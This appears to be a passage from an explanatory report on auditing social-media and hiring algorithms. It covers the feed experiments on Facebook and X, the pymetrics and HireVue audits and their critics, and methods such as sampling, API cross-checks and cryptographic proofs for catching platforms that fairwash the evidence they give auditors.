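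Unlike the Facebook experiment, this design let the researchers test what happened when people switched the algorithm on as well as off, because about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, people became more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable and less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility to the other side.

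Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. The ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, and some users started following them. When people switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one, they kept the accounts they had followed, so they still saw much of the same material.

If this is right, we would expect the Facebook study to find no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's minds. Guess and colleagues could only switch the algorithm off, because ranked feeds were the default. Meta could have tested the reverse by giving a random group of new users a chronological feed for a year and then turning ranking on.

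The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not decisive. The effect appeared among only 1,206 people, who had chosen the chronological feed and may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The platforms also differed. In 2023, X's algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones and demoted established news outlets, while the Facebook experiment took place in 2020, during an official effort to limit election falsehoods.

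The researchers' measurements were less precise because they worked without X. They had to ask most participants whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and about 85% said they mostly or always had. They could record the posts in people's feeds only for the few hundred participants who had agreed to install an extension. Like the researchers in the Facebook studies, they could not tell whether the platform had changed its algorithm during the study.

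X could not have rejected the research question, reviewed the draft or chosen which data to release, but it could have ended the experiment by removing the chronological option. Researchers could not have used this method on a platform that had never offered that option.

### The Instagram data pilot

Meta's next collaboration gave the company less influence over the choice of research. In January 2024 it announced a pilot with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, to study Instagram and the well-being of teenagers and young adults. The Center runs the selection, and an editorial board of academics reviews the proposals. Meta's only part in choosing them is to respond to requests for data.

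The Association of Population Centers' *RFP for Instagram Data Access Pilot* (2024) describes a pilot in which researchers recruit their own participants, who then consent to Meta sharing data from their accounts. For example, a team could ask 500 students about their sleep and mood each week and compare the answers with what Instagram recorded. This arrangement partly addresses Wagner's complaint that academics in the election study couldn't work with the data on their own terms.

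Meta's pilot for sharing Instagram data with researchers is small. In its *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being*, the Center for Open Science said it expected to accept about five to seven projects and warned that some types of data would be unavailable. Engadget reported in *Meta gives researchers access to Instagram data for teen mental health study* that researchers could get up to six months of data. Meta still listed the pilot among its research tools in November 2025.

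It also offers records rather than experiments. If the students who spend the most time on Instagram at night are the unhappiest, Instagram may be making them unhappy, or unhappy students may be lying awake and using their phones. To tell these apart, a team would have to change how students use Instagram, for instance by paying a random half of them to stay off it after ten o'clock. The team could do this without Meta, but it would again need Meta's permission to change how Instagram ranks posts.

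### Compared with an internal experiment

Twitter's study of political amplification, the 2020 election study and the experiment on X all compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, but they differed in who controlled the work.

| | Twitter's internal study | 2020 election study | Experiment on X without its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the question | Twitter | Academics, from what Meta would run | Academics |
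| Held the raw data | Twitter | Meta | Academics |
| Ran the analysis | Mostly Twitter's staff | Meta's staff and academics | Academics |
| Paid for the experiment | Twitter | Meta, though academics were unpaid | Academics |
| Could block publication | Twitter | Nobody, but Meta could have confidential details removed | Nobody at X |
| Length of the experiment | More than four years | Six weeks to three months | Seven weeks |

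Unlike the academics, Meta's own analysts could have worked with individual records, tried a new kind of feed, or kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, as Twitter did. They also knew when the emergency changes began, and could have withheld them from a random group of users to measure directly how much misinformation the changes prevented.

An internal team can also act on its results sooner. Facebook expected the first papers by mid-2021 at the earliest, and they appeared two years after that. To protect the project's independence, Meta's executives were not allowed to see the findings until a few weeks before publication. Wagner thought the delay made the results unlikely to lead to major changes before the 2024 election.

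Meta's employees have no guarantee that they can begin a study or that anyone outside the company will read it. In written answers to a US Senate committee, former Meta researcher Sattizahn (2025) alleged that company lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects, such as harm to children, at every stage. Sattizahn wrote that lawyers had sometimes ruled out whole studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results. The academics in the election study also needed Meta's approval for their designs, but they had a public promise that once an experiment had started, they could publish its results, whatever they were.

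## Audits by invitation inside a company's code: the pymetrics dispute

Score queries and remote execution let auditors test an algorithm without reading its code. In 2020 the hiring firm pymetrics let computer scientists from Northeastern University read the code that built its models. They concluded that the software did what pymetrics claimed. Other academics objected that pymetrics had paid for the audit, helped set its limits and then used it as advertising. In 2026 researchers with records of about four million real applications found racial disparities in pymetrics's recommendations, which the 2020 auditors had not examined.

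### What pymetrics sold

Pymetrics screened job applicants for large employers using 12 short online games, adapted from psychology experiments, rather than résumés. The games measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks, and had no winners or losers. A model then estimated how closely each applicant's play resembled that of people already good at the job.

Wilson and colleagues describe how pymetrics built a model for each client. Typically, 50 to 100 of the client's best employees in the role played the games. Pymetrics added a sample of players from its database to stand in for likely applicants, and trained the model to tell the two groups apart. The model usually recommended applicants who scored in the top half and "highly recommended" those in the top 30%.

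This method can easily reproduce an employer's past preferences. If a bank's top-rated analysts are mostly white men, and white men play some of the games differently, the model may favour white men even though it has no data on race or sex. Pymetrics therefore tested each model before release on a separate group, usually of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex. It searched for the combination of game features that predicted well with the least disparity, and if no model was fair enough, it released none.

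### The four-fifths rule

Pymetrics took its definition of "fair enough" from the four-fifths rule, which US regulators set out in 1978 in their guidelines on selecting employees. The rule compares how often different groups succeed:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

An impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a seemingly neutral procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the model recommends 120 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, and the model fails. If it had recommended three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the model would have passed.

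The ratio can mislead when few people apply. If six of ten men and four of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but a difference of two people could easily be luck. If 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women pass, the ratio is the same, but luck is no longer a plausible explanation. Investigators therefore also check whether the difference is statistically significant.

The ratio also depends on the cutoff the employer chooses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply. A model that recommends half of all applicants might choose 52% of the men and 48% of the women, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, those with high enough scores on the same model might be 12% of the men and 8% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. For this reason, pymetrics tested its models at both of its usual cutoffs.

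An employer whose test fails the rule may still be within the law if it can show that the test serves a business need. A useless test can also pass, since choosing applicants by tossing a coin would satisfy the rule.

### Five questions about the code

Northeastern and pymetrics signed a contract in March 2020, and the team did the work that summer. The contract limited the audit to pymetrics's claim that all its models satisfied the four-fifths rule. The team chose five questions about this claim and did not tell pymetrics in advance how it would test them.

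- Did the code apply the rule correctly? The auditors read it and found that it did, for men and women and for five categories of race and ethnicity.
- Did the models use race or sex to score people? They did not, and they did not use obvious stand-ins such as postcodes either.
- Could a dishonest client get a biased model past the test? The auditors tried to do this with manipulated data on the client's employees. Either the code produced a model that passed, or it found no acceptable model and stopped.
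- Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? The software did not prevent it, because a data scientist could skip the test and upload the model anyway. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.
- Did the way pymetrics cleaned its data hide bias? When a player skipped part of a game, the code filled the gap with the median result for all players. The auditors found that some racial groups had more gaps than others and that groups often played differently, so the median might suit some players badly. They filled the gaps by other methods and tested the model again, and it still passed at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile.

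The material consisted of eight "notebooks", documents that combine code with a record of its results. One was a blank template, and the other seven came from completed projects. Pymetrics drew five of the seven at random from the previous six months, so the auditors had to trust it to draw them fairly. Only one notebook came with its full data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

The auditors could not directly check whether the 10,000 or so past players in the test group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. Pymetrics gave them figures on players' countries and occupations, and its own study of the question, which compared its survey with the records of four clients. The auditors found this partly reassuring. They wrote that, overall, pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to the limits they had listed.

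### Payment, publication and scope

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a research grant to the university, and the team received the full amount before delivering its findings. This meant the auditors could not lose their fee over a bad result, though they might still have lost future work with pymetrics or other companies.

Wilson and colleagues considered working for free but decided that this would set a precedent only well-funded academics could follow, and would exploit the graduate students who did much of the work on such projects.

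The contract let the team publish its results even if they reflected badly on pymetrics. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly. It could comment on drafts, but the auditors had the final say. The company's code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential.

The team posted the contract, budget and work plan on the web page *Algorithm Audits*. Wilson also signed an agreement not to work for any of pymetrics's competitors. This protected the company's secrets but did little for the auditors' independence. A ban on working for pymetrics would have helped more.

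The team agreed in advance not to question three of the company's choices: the four-fifths rule, the categories of race and sex, and testing for bias after training a model instead of building fairness into the training. It also agreed not to test combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. An invented example shows how much an audit could miss by leaving out these combinations. Each cell gives the number of people recommended.

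| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 110 of 200 |
| Women | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 210 of 400 |

Women's selection rate is 91% of men's, and Black applicants' rate is 91% of white applicants', so the model passes both tests. But Black women are selected only two-thirds as often as white women or Black men. According to the audit paper, pymetrics was interested in studying such combinations, but feared legal trouble if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise.

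The auditors did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, because as computer scientists they did not feel qualified to judge. They also left out something that later mattered, the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use. These checks compared the recommendations real applicants received.

### The objections

The audit paper appeared in March 2021 at FAccT, the leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. That December, 19 researchers wrote privately to its executive committee about the conference's direction. Among other things, they objected to audits that the audited companies had sponsored and co-written, and to the lack of a rule requiring authors to disclose their funding.

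The next year, three of the signatories published *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), which used the pymetrics paper as its main example of research with a conflict of interest. They pointed out that pymetrics had funded the Northeastern team and that four of the pymetrics paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. They doubted that the conference would have received the paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims. They drew a comparison with medicine, where company-funded trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do.

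Young and colleagues also criticised the conference. Reviewers saw the paper without its authors' names and may not have known who had paid for it. Wilson sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper, although Young and colleagues do not say that he influenced the decision.

Critics also argued that by accepting the four-fifths rule, the auditors had accepted a very narrow idea of fairness and ignored the imbalance of power between employers and job seekers. They suggested that products like pymetrics's are useful to employers partly because they help them defend against discrimination claims.

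Finally, they objected that pymetrics was advertising its product as "independently audited", citing a company blog post titled "Third-Party Auditing: Why We Invited External Experts into Our Codebase". They date the post to May 2020, before the auditors had any results, so if the date is right, the post can't be evidence that pymetrics exploited the paper's acceptance. But pymetrics did promote its "audited AI" in a 2021 press release.

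Young and colleagues disclosed a possible conflict of their own, a social relationship with the founder of Parity, which they describe as a competitor of pymetrics.

The audit paper had already answered some of this. It disclosed the payment and the limits on scope, and stated that pymetrics had contributed to the background and discussion but had not written or altered the methods or results. It also argued that cooperation gave independent experts access without the company having to fear for its trade secrets. An outsider could have played the games but not read the code or seen how pymetrics tested its models.

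### Bias, scope and labelling

The objections about money, authorship and peer review concern bias. Readers can partly test the objection about authorship, because the Northeastern team also wrote a report without pymetrics. That report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, has the same five findings and verdict as the joint paper, so the company's employees did not soften the results when they joined as authors.

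The joint paper may have softened the description of the product. The team's own report describes a service "designed to filter out applicants", while the joint paper describes one designed "to surface the applicants with the greatest potential". Both descriptions are accurate, but the second sounds like an advertisement.

The doubt about whether a negative result would have been published is harder to dismiss. Northeastern had the right to publish alone, but a joint paper needed both sides to agree. Pymetrics knew its own code before it invited the auditors, and had already published its tool for measuring adverse impact. A company that expected to fail would probably not have asked for an audit, so one honest success is weak evidence about hiring software in general.

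Nobody has shown that the auditors answered any of their five questions incorrectly. But outsiders can't repeat the work, because the code is secret. At pymetrics' request, even the team's report omits the section on how the company trained its models.

The fairness objections concern the audit's scope, so a different source of funding would not have resolved them. An unpaid auditor who asked the same five questions would have reached the same answers and still not known whether the games could identify a good employee. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) also argue in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* that audits of hiring tools often fail to examine the assumptions behind the tools' claims. A test that sorts applicants by an irrelevant skill wastes their time and keeps some of them from getting a job, even if it affects every race equally.

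Wilson and colleagues can reasonably defend their choice to test against the four-fifths rule, a clear standard that came from regulators and that pymetrics had publicly promised to meet. But they could have kept that standard and still asked to see how real applicants had fared.

The complaint about advertising concerns how the audit was labelled. Raji and colleagues, whose terms the audit paper discusses, reserve "external audit" for work by people with no ties to the company and no privileged access. Wilson and colleagues accepted that their work did not meet this definition and called it a cooperative audit. Yet they also called it "an independent audit" in their abstract and hoped it would encourage more "third-party" audits. Pymetrics's marketing therefore repeated a word that the auditors had used themselves.

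Others would not call it an audit. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, a group that trains and certifies AI auditors, calls the pymetrics and HireVue reports "a consulting gig". That description seems unfair to the Northeastern team, which tested the system with hostile data and could publish whatever it found, but it fits the HireVue report better.

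### The HireVue audit

HireVue, another company that screens applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA in 2020. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about harmful algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, in which recent graduates and other early-career candidates answered questions on video and played games. The software ranked them on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

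ORCAA began by asking HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neurodivergent candidates how the software might fail and what that would mean for them. It arranged their concerns in a grid, agreed with HireVue on which were most serious, and listed steps for dealing with each one.

The process led to at least one practical change. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little speech to score, and minority candidates' videos were more likely to be set aside. HireVue traced this largely to very short answers, such as "I don't know". It decided that its models had been trained on enough short answers to score them, and the gap closed. The report does not say whether those candidates then did better or worse.

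ORCAA did not test HireVue's code or training data. HireVue's chief data scientist said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company had not restricted access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on the people the software affected. ORCAA also took HireVue's word for which repairs it had made.

The dispute began when HireVue (2021) announced the results. Its press release accurately quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But it called the audited case "representative", whereas the report describes it as "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". HireVue later told The Markup that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates took, which may be true but was not one of the auditor's findings.

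HireVue also said it had made the report public. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, anyone who signed a legal agreement could read its eight pages. A journalist might hesitate to sign, though, and most job applicants would never try to get the report.

| | Pymetrics audit | HireVue audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | University team | Consultancy |
| Subject | Code for building and testing models | One assessment for early-career candidates |
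| Main evidence | Eight notebooks and one client's data | Company documents and interviews |
| Taken on trust | That the code and data were genuine | That HireVue had made the promised repairs |
| What readers could see | Paper, contract, and report with one section removed | Short report, after signing an agreement |

The policy researcher Alex Engler compared the two audits in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* and found the pymetrics audit much more thorough. He noted that each auditor took money from the company it audited, but that the Northeastern academics had other income while ORCAA, a consultancy, depended on clients. This may explain part of the difference in thoroughness, but with only two cases, the effect of funding is hard to separate from that of method, since ORCAA set out to collect people's concerns and the Northeastern team set out to test code.

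O'Neil told The Markup that companies most often turn her down because their lawyers fear that if an audit finds a problem they can't fix, they will no longer be able to say they didn't know about it. A company with that worry has good reason to prefer a narrow audit or none.

### Four million applications

The 2020 audit tested models before release, while *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened to real applicants. Researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities led the study and name pymetrics as the source of their data. It covers 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

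Taken together, the recommendations satisfied the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was 0.90. Pymetrics's own researchers had published a similar analysis in 2023 and found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. These figures count only differences that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing hundreds of positions. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants rises to 17.6%.

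The affected positions were often popular, receiving 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants as often as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

An average can hide this. Suppose ten jobs attract equal numbers of applicants, and every model recommends 58% of the white applicants. Nine models recommend 54% of the Black applicants and the tenth recommends 35%. Across all ten jobs the Black rate is 52.1%, for a ratio of 0.90, but at the tenth job the ratio is 0.60.

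Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, gives a different example in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. A model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and the two errors would cancel out. That can happen, but the study found an adverse impact on white applicants in only 0.5% of positions. Most of the serious disparities therefore ran in one direction, and milder results for other jobs probably diluted them.

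The study also found that some applicants failed repeatedly across jobs, a harm that checking a single job could not reveal. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so someone whose style of play suited few models could keep failing. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would produce.

The results are limited, partly because only 40% of applicants stated their race. Pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Both figures may be right, because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers also did not know whom the employers hired or how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

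### What the new findings mean for the 2020 audit

Wilson and colleagues asked whether pymetrics's code correctly tested new models on a group of past players. The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues did not re-examine that question. Both findings can be true, because a model can treat past players equally and still treat the applicants for a particular job unequally. For example, a job in London might attract mostly recent graduates from one racial group and mostly older workers from another, and people of different ages might play the games differently.

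The code tested each model separately, so the 2020 audit did not go wrong by averaging across jobs. The company itself published the analysis that averaged the models. The two studies also looked at different sets of models. The auditors inspected seven completed projects and warned that their conclusions did not cover models that pymetrics had customised for a client or built at other times.

The new findings weaken one of the audit's reassurances. Wilson and colleagues had recognised that the test group might not resemble real applicants, but considered this a limited problem because pymetrics said it rechecked its deployed models and replaced any that failed. They had not audited those checks. If the checks had worked quickly and reliably, adverse impact at one position in ten would be surprising. However, pymetrics may eventually have caught and replaced some of the failing models.

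A wider audit might have found the problem earlier. The records begin in December 2018, so pymetrics already had results for real applicants when the Northeastern team arrived in 2020. The team could have asked for the selection rates for each job without changing the definition of fairness. Bommasani and colleagues now recommend that auditors ask for these rates, and note that the guidance for New York City's hiring audit law seems to allow companies to pool their data instead.

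The 2026 researchers also depended on pymetrics. The company supplied the data, discussed with them how to clean it and ran its models on a sample of applicants at their request. It had 30 days to review the paper and could remove only confidential information, much as in 2020. This time, though, no pymetrics employee was an author, and the researchers had the outcomes of real applications. They cite Young and colleagues in explaining why pymetrics had no power to edit or veto their work.

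Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily. Pymetrics collected applicants' race and gave the data to researchers, who used it to find disparities. The researchers could not have found such disparities at a competitor that never asked about race.

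## How auditors can check evidence a platform supplies

The auditors who read pymetrics's code had to assume that the company used that same code in practice. Most hybrid audits depend on a similar assumption, and if it is false, even an impartial auditor will publish a wrong result. The evidence may be wrong because of an honest error, like several of the faults researchers found in TikTok's API, or because of fairwashing, in which a company makes a system look fairer to an auditor than it is in use. Auditors can check for both by comparing the company's answers with records from other sources. They can also ask for a mathematical proof of how the company computed an answer, or trace published code to see where it stops.

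### Comparing an API with the public site

*On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a regulator with two sources of data on a platform. The API supplies exactly the data the regulator wants, but requests reveal who is asking, so the platform could alter its answers. Scraping the site as an ordinary user is slower and yields only what users can see, but the data is harder for the platform to manipulate.

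What the paper calls a "proxy" describes how far the two sources should agree:

φ(A, B) = probability that the API gives answers A, when the site shows B

The auditor chooses a minimum, ζ, and treats the sources as consistent if φ is at least ζ. With a perfect proxy, the scraped data determine exactly what the API should return, while a poor proxy is no better than guessing. For example, if the API and the web page both give a post's number of likes, the two numbers should be the same.

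The paper calls an API "verifiable" if the auditor can check every answer against scraped data, and "necessary" if the auditor can't reach an accurate conclusion without it. Its main result is that no API can be both. If scraped data are good enough to check every answer, the auditor could collect enough of them to do the whole audit without the API. But if the API supplies something the auditor can't get or infer elsewhere, the regulator "can only blindly trust the API".

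This is a problem for the more ambitious hybrid audits, because the site shows like counts but not relevance scores. An auditor who queried a ranking model, as Imana and colleagues proposed, could check the scores only roughly, by seeing whether posts with high scores appeared near the top of people's feeds.

A verifiable API is still useful, because scraping everything is slow. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a video site with 1,000 creators, a third of whom secretly earned ten times as much per view as the rest. The site hid this by understating the earnings of a fifth of the favoured creators, about 7% of all creators. To check one creator's earnings, the auditor had to look up all of their videos. With about 200 queries, roughly half of them used for such checks, the auditor had a 96% chance of catching at least one false answer and could still estimate the pay gap with a margin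 of error of 10%.

A proxy can also settle an audit without confirming every answer. If a site rounds view counts to the nearest thousand, the university team can't confirm that an Orange post had 30,412 views, but it can still confirm that Orange posts drew about 50% more views than Blue posts.

### How many items to check

Suppose the API gives the team view counts for 20,000 posts, and 5% of the counts are false. The team picks 60 posts at random and looks up each one on the site. Each check has a 95% chance of landing on a true count, so the chance of missing every false one is

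0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6%

The number of checks an audit team needs depends heavily on the share of false answers and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer, the team needs 59 checks if 5% of the answers are false, 299 if 1% are false and 2,995 if 0.1% are false. Sixty checks without a mismatch therefore make widespread tampering unlikely, but the platform could still have changed a few important posts.

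The calculation depends above all on the platform not knowing which posts the team will check. If it knew, it could report those 60 truthfully and falsify any of the others. The platform could easily identify the sample if the team always checked the most popular posts, or looked up each post on the site just before requesting it from the API. A safer method is to save all the API's responses first, then draw the sample at random and visit the pages from ordinary accounts.

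The site must also show the team what it shows everyone else. If the platform recognises the team's browser, it can display the same false number in both places. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by changing IP addresses and browsing as ordinary users do.

To find posts that the API left out, auditors have to start from posts they saw on the site and look for them in the API, because a sample drawn from the API's results can't include the missing posts. AI Forensics found TikTok's missing videos this way.

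Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) similarly argue in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* that a fault is easier to prove than to rule out. If a travel site promises to list flights by price, one expensive flight above a cheaper one proves that it broke the promise. A thousand correct searches show only that violations are probably rare. They also warn that a court may reject evidence based on personal data the auditor had no right to use.

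### Allowing for honest mismatches

View counts rise between an API request and a visit to the page, so even an honest platform will produce some mismatches between the two. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, a rewrite of the 2023 paper, works out how many mismatches an auditor should tolerate.

Its example is a hiring tool whose API records each applicant's gender, while the public application form asks only for a name. The auditor guesses gender from the last letters of French first names and is right 94.2% of the time. In 127 checks, wrong guesses alone would produce about seven mismatches, so the auditor should suspect manipulation only if the count is clearly higher.

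The team tested this on census records, with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The model gave women a favourable result 24% as often as men, below the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. The simulated platform passed an audit through its API by reversing about a third of women's unfavourable results. The paper reports that 127 checks, out of 750 queries, caught this manipulation 70% of the time. The paper's own formula gives close to 100% for the same inputs, so the 70% is only a rough guide.

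The auditor must estimate the expected rate of mismatches without the platform's help. If the platform could convince the auditor that guessing gender from names fails 30% of the time, it could hide many false answers among the supposed errors. A census or a survey of first names would be a safer source for the estimate.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, give the auditor a private set of cases with known correct answers instead of a second way to observe the platform. A platform that changes its answers to look fair will probably get more of these cases wrong. This method works for a model that predicts income, but a social media feed has no correct order to check against.

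*Leveraging Imperfect Sources* goes too far in treating any mismatch between an API and a site showing the same data as a sign of intentional manipulation. TikTok's API dropped public videos because a deleted one was in the same batch, which looks much more like a bug than manipulation. The direction of the errors is better evidence of intent, because a bug would be unlikely to lower the counts for Orange posts but not for Blue posts.

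### Proofs that a committed model produced an answer

Cryptography lets a company prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, without the auditor having to run the model. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters. It can't later switch to different parameters without the code failing to match. The auditor then sends an input, and the company returns the output with a proof that

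output = F(W, x, r)

where F is the published procedure for running the model, W is the committed set of parameters, x is the input and r is a random seed that the company did not choose. The auditor checks the proof with a program. A company that used other parameters would have almost no chance of producing a proof that passed. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", it also reveals nothing about the parameters.

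*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for testing trained language models, requires the developer to commit to a model before the auditor picks the test material, so the developer can't adjust the model to do well on the test.

Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for large models. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them as a product, and that the extra cost was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, a prototype meant to let users confirm that an answer came from the model the provider claims to be running. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as generating the answer.

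A second system, described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), appeared the same month and proved all the steps of a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. Proving a text of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, took 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and cost 6.4 cents. An auditor with 4,000 test questions of that length would pay about $256 and wait a little over four days. That is cheap for an audit, but few companies would multiply their computing costs by 40 or more to prove every answer they give the public.

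Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary decimal arithmetic on graphics processors can give slightly different results between runs. Solberg found that the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Unless the company also serves the whole-number version to users, the proof covers a model similar but not identical to the one they use.

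Even a perfect proof would not remove the main risk of fairwashing. A company could commit to a fair model, prove that this model produced every answer the auditor received, and run a different model for everyone else. The auditor would need proofs of answers that real users had received, all tied to the same commitment. The company would not have to prove every answer, as long as it had to be able to prove any that the auditor later picked at random. If 5% of answers came from another model, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95.4% of the time.

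A proof also doesn't verify what went into the model. If a social network removed Orange posts before the ranking model scored the rest, the network could still truthfully prove every score.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes proving randomly chosen pieces of the computation as the company runs it, without converting the model to whole numbers. This saves computation, but under the default settings a company could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

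Song designed the system to catch companies that save money by substituting a cheaper model, and explicitly excluded small changes made to an answer after the full computation. An auditor looking for bias may care most about these changes, since altering a few words in a long assessment of a job applicant could reverse its meaning.

### What X's published code establishes

In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer reported how much of X's published code an outside auditor could follow, which bears on whether the code makes checks like these unnecessary.

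The code runs to about 615,000 lines. The two researchers started where it assembles the "For You" feed and traced each decision back to the setting, model or data behind it. They set aside code that the current feed never reaches, including leftover code from 2023 that refers 36 times to settings missing from the release. Otherwise, they could have mistaken these remnants of an older system for settings X is keeping secret.

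They sorted the parts of the system into four classes, according to how much an outsider can see.

| Class | What the auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The feed drops candidate posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the value X uses | A lower score for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| Interface only | A request to an outside service, and the kind of result it returns | Grok's labels for spam and violence |
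| Opaque | Only a name | An internal list of "evergreen" posts |

The code was detailed enough to test one politically sensitive claim. Grok, X's language model, can label a post as left, right or neutral, and according to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used the label as a filter, score adjustment or model input. But the system can record how many posts with each label a given user receives. They couldn't tell whether X had switched this on, or whether it used the records for advertising.

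This finding would only partly reassure someone who suspected X of favouring the Orange Party, since a ranking model can favour a party without using any political label.

The 13 gaps in the published code include the ranking model, its weights and the instructions Grok follows when it labels a post. An auditor can see that X may remove a post as spam but not what counts as spam. Even with Grok's instructions and parameters, an auditor would also need the labels X had stored, because the model might label the same post differently when run again.

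Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository has had only two substantial updates since its first release. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the separate, rewritten version that X published in January 2026, so their findings may describe a system that X has partly replaced.

Auditors can test predictions based on published code. If ordinary posts a week old kept appearing among the ranked recommendations in volunteers' feeds, the 48-hour rule in the released code could not fully explain how X filters posts by age. The test would have to exclude videos, because the feed's video carousel relies on code that X has not released.

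Bekavac and Mayer ask for the settings X really uses, a list of which parts are live, and releases dated to match changes in the feed. An outsider could then at least tell which version of the system a finding applied to.

### Checking a platform against its users' records

In *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, Hacohen (2023) argues that hiring outside auditors doesn't solve the conflict of interest if all their information comes from the platform. Hacohen proposes audits that users lead or assist, partly to check what companies report about themselves. For example, an auditor could compare a platform's official policy on removing content with users' records of what it removed. Regulators might also reward users who report unexplained removals.

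Users' records can preserve posts that are no longer available through the API or on the site. Suppose moderators deleted many Orange posts after an election, and the API no longer returns them. Volunteers whose browser extensions saved their feeds during the campaign would still have copies, so auditors could see what the platform had recommended and what it later deleted.

Auditors can also test a platform's totals against the feeds that volunteers share with them. Suppose a social network reports that a fifth of its users saw a certain post. Among 500 randomly chosen users, about 100 should have seen it, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 82 or above 118. If only 60 of 500 volunteers had seen it, either the network's figure was wrong or the volunteers were unusual. The second explanation is often plausible, because people who agree to share their feeds may be more interested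 in politics than others. The auditors could check by comparing the volunteers' ages, politics and hours online with those of people in an independent survey.

Volunteers who share their data are a better check than a few fake accounts, which the platform may learn to spot. The platform would find it hard to guess which of its millions of users will volunteer, so it can't easily prepare honest answers for them alone.

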